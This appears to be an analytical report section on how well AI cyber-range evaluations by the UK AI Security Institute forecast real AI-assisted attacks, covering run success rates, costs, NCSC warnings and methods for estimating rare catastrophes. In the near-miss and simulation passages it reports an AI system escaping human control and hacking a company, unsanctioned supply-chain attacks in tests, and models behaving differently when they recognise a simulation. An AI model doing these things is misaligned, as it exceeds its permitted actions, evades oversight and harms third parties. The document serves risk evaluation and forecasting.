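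Cybersecurity offers a better chance than biology to compare tests with outcomes, because cyberattacks are frequent. AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack without human help. One of these ranges, The Last Ones, is the 32-step network used to test Kimi K3. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the network attack test, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The test network had planted weaknesses, no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against good defences.

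AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a better-protected network with no planted route for an attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run. The table also includes results from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* on The Last Ones.

| Network | Planted route | Model | Successful runs |
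| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones | Yes | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Yes | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Yes | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | No | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | No | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | No | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release, as Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The model's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

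Test preparation probably doesn't explain these results, because nobody had used Zero Energy before. AISI had also attributed earlier gains in cyberattack ability largely to general improvements in autonomy and programming, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

The conditions still favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error gave them more internal access than AISI had intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. The network had automated security controls but no security team, and it was smaller than most company networks. AISI had also turned off the models' cyber safeguards. OpenAI then launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for users who wanted broader access.

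### Whether the tests forecast the attacks

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as Martin reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). Attackers took automated frameworks that security teams had designed to test their own defences and combined them with cheap open models or with access to closed models bought from illegal resellers. The NCSC found that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

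The Zero Energy results came too late to forecast a rise that began in September. The results on The Last Ones came five months before the rise, and AISI said in April that more models with such abilities were likely. In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI would transform cyberattack and defence within months. These warnings were right about the direction, but none gave a rule for converting a score on a range into a number of attacks, so nobody can calculate the size of their error.

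AISI's work on open models was closer to what happened. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, recent open models performed about as well as closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Adding that delay to April gives August to November, which fits the NCSC's date well. But AISI warned that its results could not predict whether open models would repeat the large jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Test results conflict on whether open models had caught up. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps in July, still below Mythos Preview's 22 in April, but GLM-5.3's CyberGym score in August suggested that open models had caught up.

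Attackers may not have needed a model as good as Mythos Preview. If they were exploiting familiar weaknesses, low cost may have mattered more than high scores. AISI estimates that a long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker with $8,500 could afford 100 runs with Opus 4.6 or about 7,100 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. At invented success rates of 5 per cent for Opus 4.6 and 0.2 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the attacker would succeed about five times with Opus 4.6 and 14 times with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A forecast based on success rates alone would wrongly predict more successful attacks with Opus 4.6.

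A stolen or resold account may give an attacker a leading model, so the model's score is relevant. But the attacker gets access only if the developer's controls on who can use the model fail, so an evaluator forecasting harm through this route would have to test those controls separately.

The outcome is uncertain too. The NCSC did not give a number for the rise. Some attackers may have switched from manual methods to AI, in which case AI-assisted attacks would have risen more than total harm. The automated frameworks are also easy to detect, so these attacks may have been more visible than others.

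Reports of harm can also arrive late. On 3 November, the NCSC warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents, but experts had not yet seen an increase in exploitation to match the number of flaws that AI was uncovering (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). Three weeks later, the NCSC said the rise in AI-assisted attacks had begun in September. The experts and the NCSC may have been describing different things, but an evaluator who scored the spring's warnings at the start of November could easily have counted them as false alarms.

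Defenders were also responding throughout this period. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reported that the NCSC had told organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent security updates. By November, major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of Linux had fixed more than 1,000 in a month. Without this work, the rise in attacks might have been larger. But AI helped find many of the flaws, so the companies might have fixed many of them without any warning. Publicity about what models can do may also have encouraged attackers to try them. It is therefore unknown whether the warnings increased or reduced attacks overall, and there was no comparison group for estimating their effect.

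The tests therefore gave good reason to expect more AI-assisted attacks within months, but little basis for predicting their number or the large role of cheap models and resold accounts.

AISI's forecasts of capability are easier to score. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised this to every 4.7 months. Over six months, these rates imply growth by factors of about 1.7 and 2.4. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models then surpassed the earlier projections. An evaluator can use such errors to improve forecasts of the next score, but not to predict how many attacks will follow from it.

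The NCSC has also published projections of the cyber threat to 2028. Its *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) calls it "highly likely" that AI will increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency. Scoring this forecast would require choosing a measure of each, a starting level and a probability. It would also help to state what defences the forecast assumes, because the NCSC wants organisations to improve theirs. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC advised them to expose fewer systems to the internet and install security updates within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

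### Harms too rare to count

Catastrophes are the hardest case for all of these methods. After ten years without one, the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval for the yearly risk is still about 26 per cent. Getting that upper bound below 1.5 per cent takes about 200 years without a catastrophe, and below 0.3 per cent about 1,000. Models and safeguards would change many times in that period, so the early years would be weak evidence about the later ones. Randomising forecasts doesn't help when there are no outcomes to compare.

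This objection is correct for any rule that directly forecasts the yearly chance of a catastrophe. An evaluator can still check some of the steps that would lead to a catastrophe, such as whether a model helps an attacker, how often controls fail and how many people attempt an attack.

Uplift trials, like the one with beginners in a biology laboratory, can calibrate the first of these. The experimenter chooses the safeguards and assigns people to groups at random, so nobody's reaction to a forecast affects the comparison. A trial could also give some participants a model with its filters on and others the same model with its filters off, to estimate the harm under each set of safeguards for that task. Cyber trials would be especially practical because an attack on a simulated network succeeds or fails within hours or days. But none of these trials can show how many people would attempt a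 real attack.

Near misses can help calibrate estimates of how often controls fail. In July 2026, an OpenAI system trained to look for security flaws escaped human control and hacked another company, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026). AISI has also published a report on unsanctioned behaviour by an AI agent during a routine cyber test.

Near misses such as escapes are more useful for detecting changes in risk than for estimating its level. Suppose there are 20 escapes a year for ten years and none leads to a catastrophe. The 95 per cent upper limit on the probability of catastrophe is then about 1.5 per cent for each escape, or 26 per cent a year. Ten years without a catastrophe would give the same annual limit even if no escapes had been recorded. But if the number of escapes doubles and the share that would become catastrophic stays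 the same, the risk from escapes also doubles, and the evaluator can detect this long before a catastrophe happens. Reporting has to be consistent, since a new duty to report could by itself double the number of known escapes. Organisations also change their controls after an incident, as AISI did for its tests, so older near misses become less representative.

Simulations can produce many more near misses. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Evaluators can repeat such a test hundreds of times with the same safeguards, though a model that recognises the simulation may behave differently outside it.

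Incident reports are the best of these sources for common harms. Forecasters can use them to calibrate estimates of how often attacks happen, how much damage they do and which routes attackers use. To check forecasts against them, investigators would need to record which model the attacker used, how the attacker got access, which safeguards were active and what forecast was public at the time. Many victims never report attacks, and some cannot tell whether the attacker used AI, so changes in reporting can look like changes in harm.

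An evaluator might also estimate rare harms by extending the pattern of common ones. If 1,000 attacks a year cost over $1 million, 100 cost over $10 million and ten cost over $100 million, the same pattern implies one a year that costs over $1 billion. Small errors in the pattern can change this estimate a lot. If each tenfold increase in cost divided the number of attacks by eight instead of ten, there would be about two such attacks a year instead of one. The method also assumes that large losses have the same causes as small ones, which is plausible for ransomware. It is harder to apply to engineered epidemics because there are few small ones to count.
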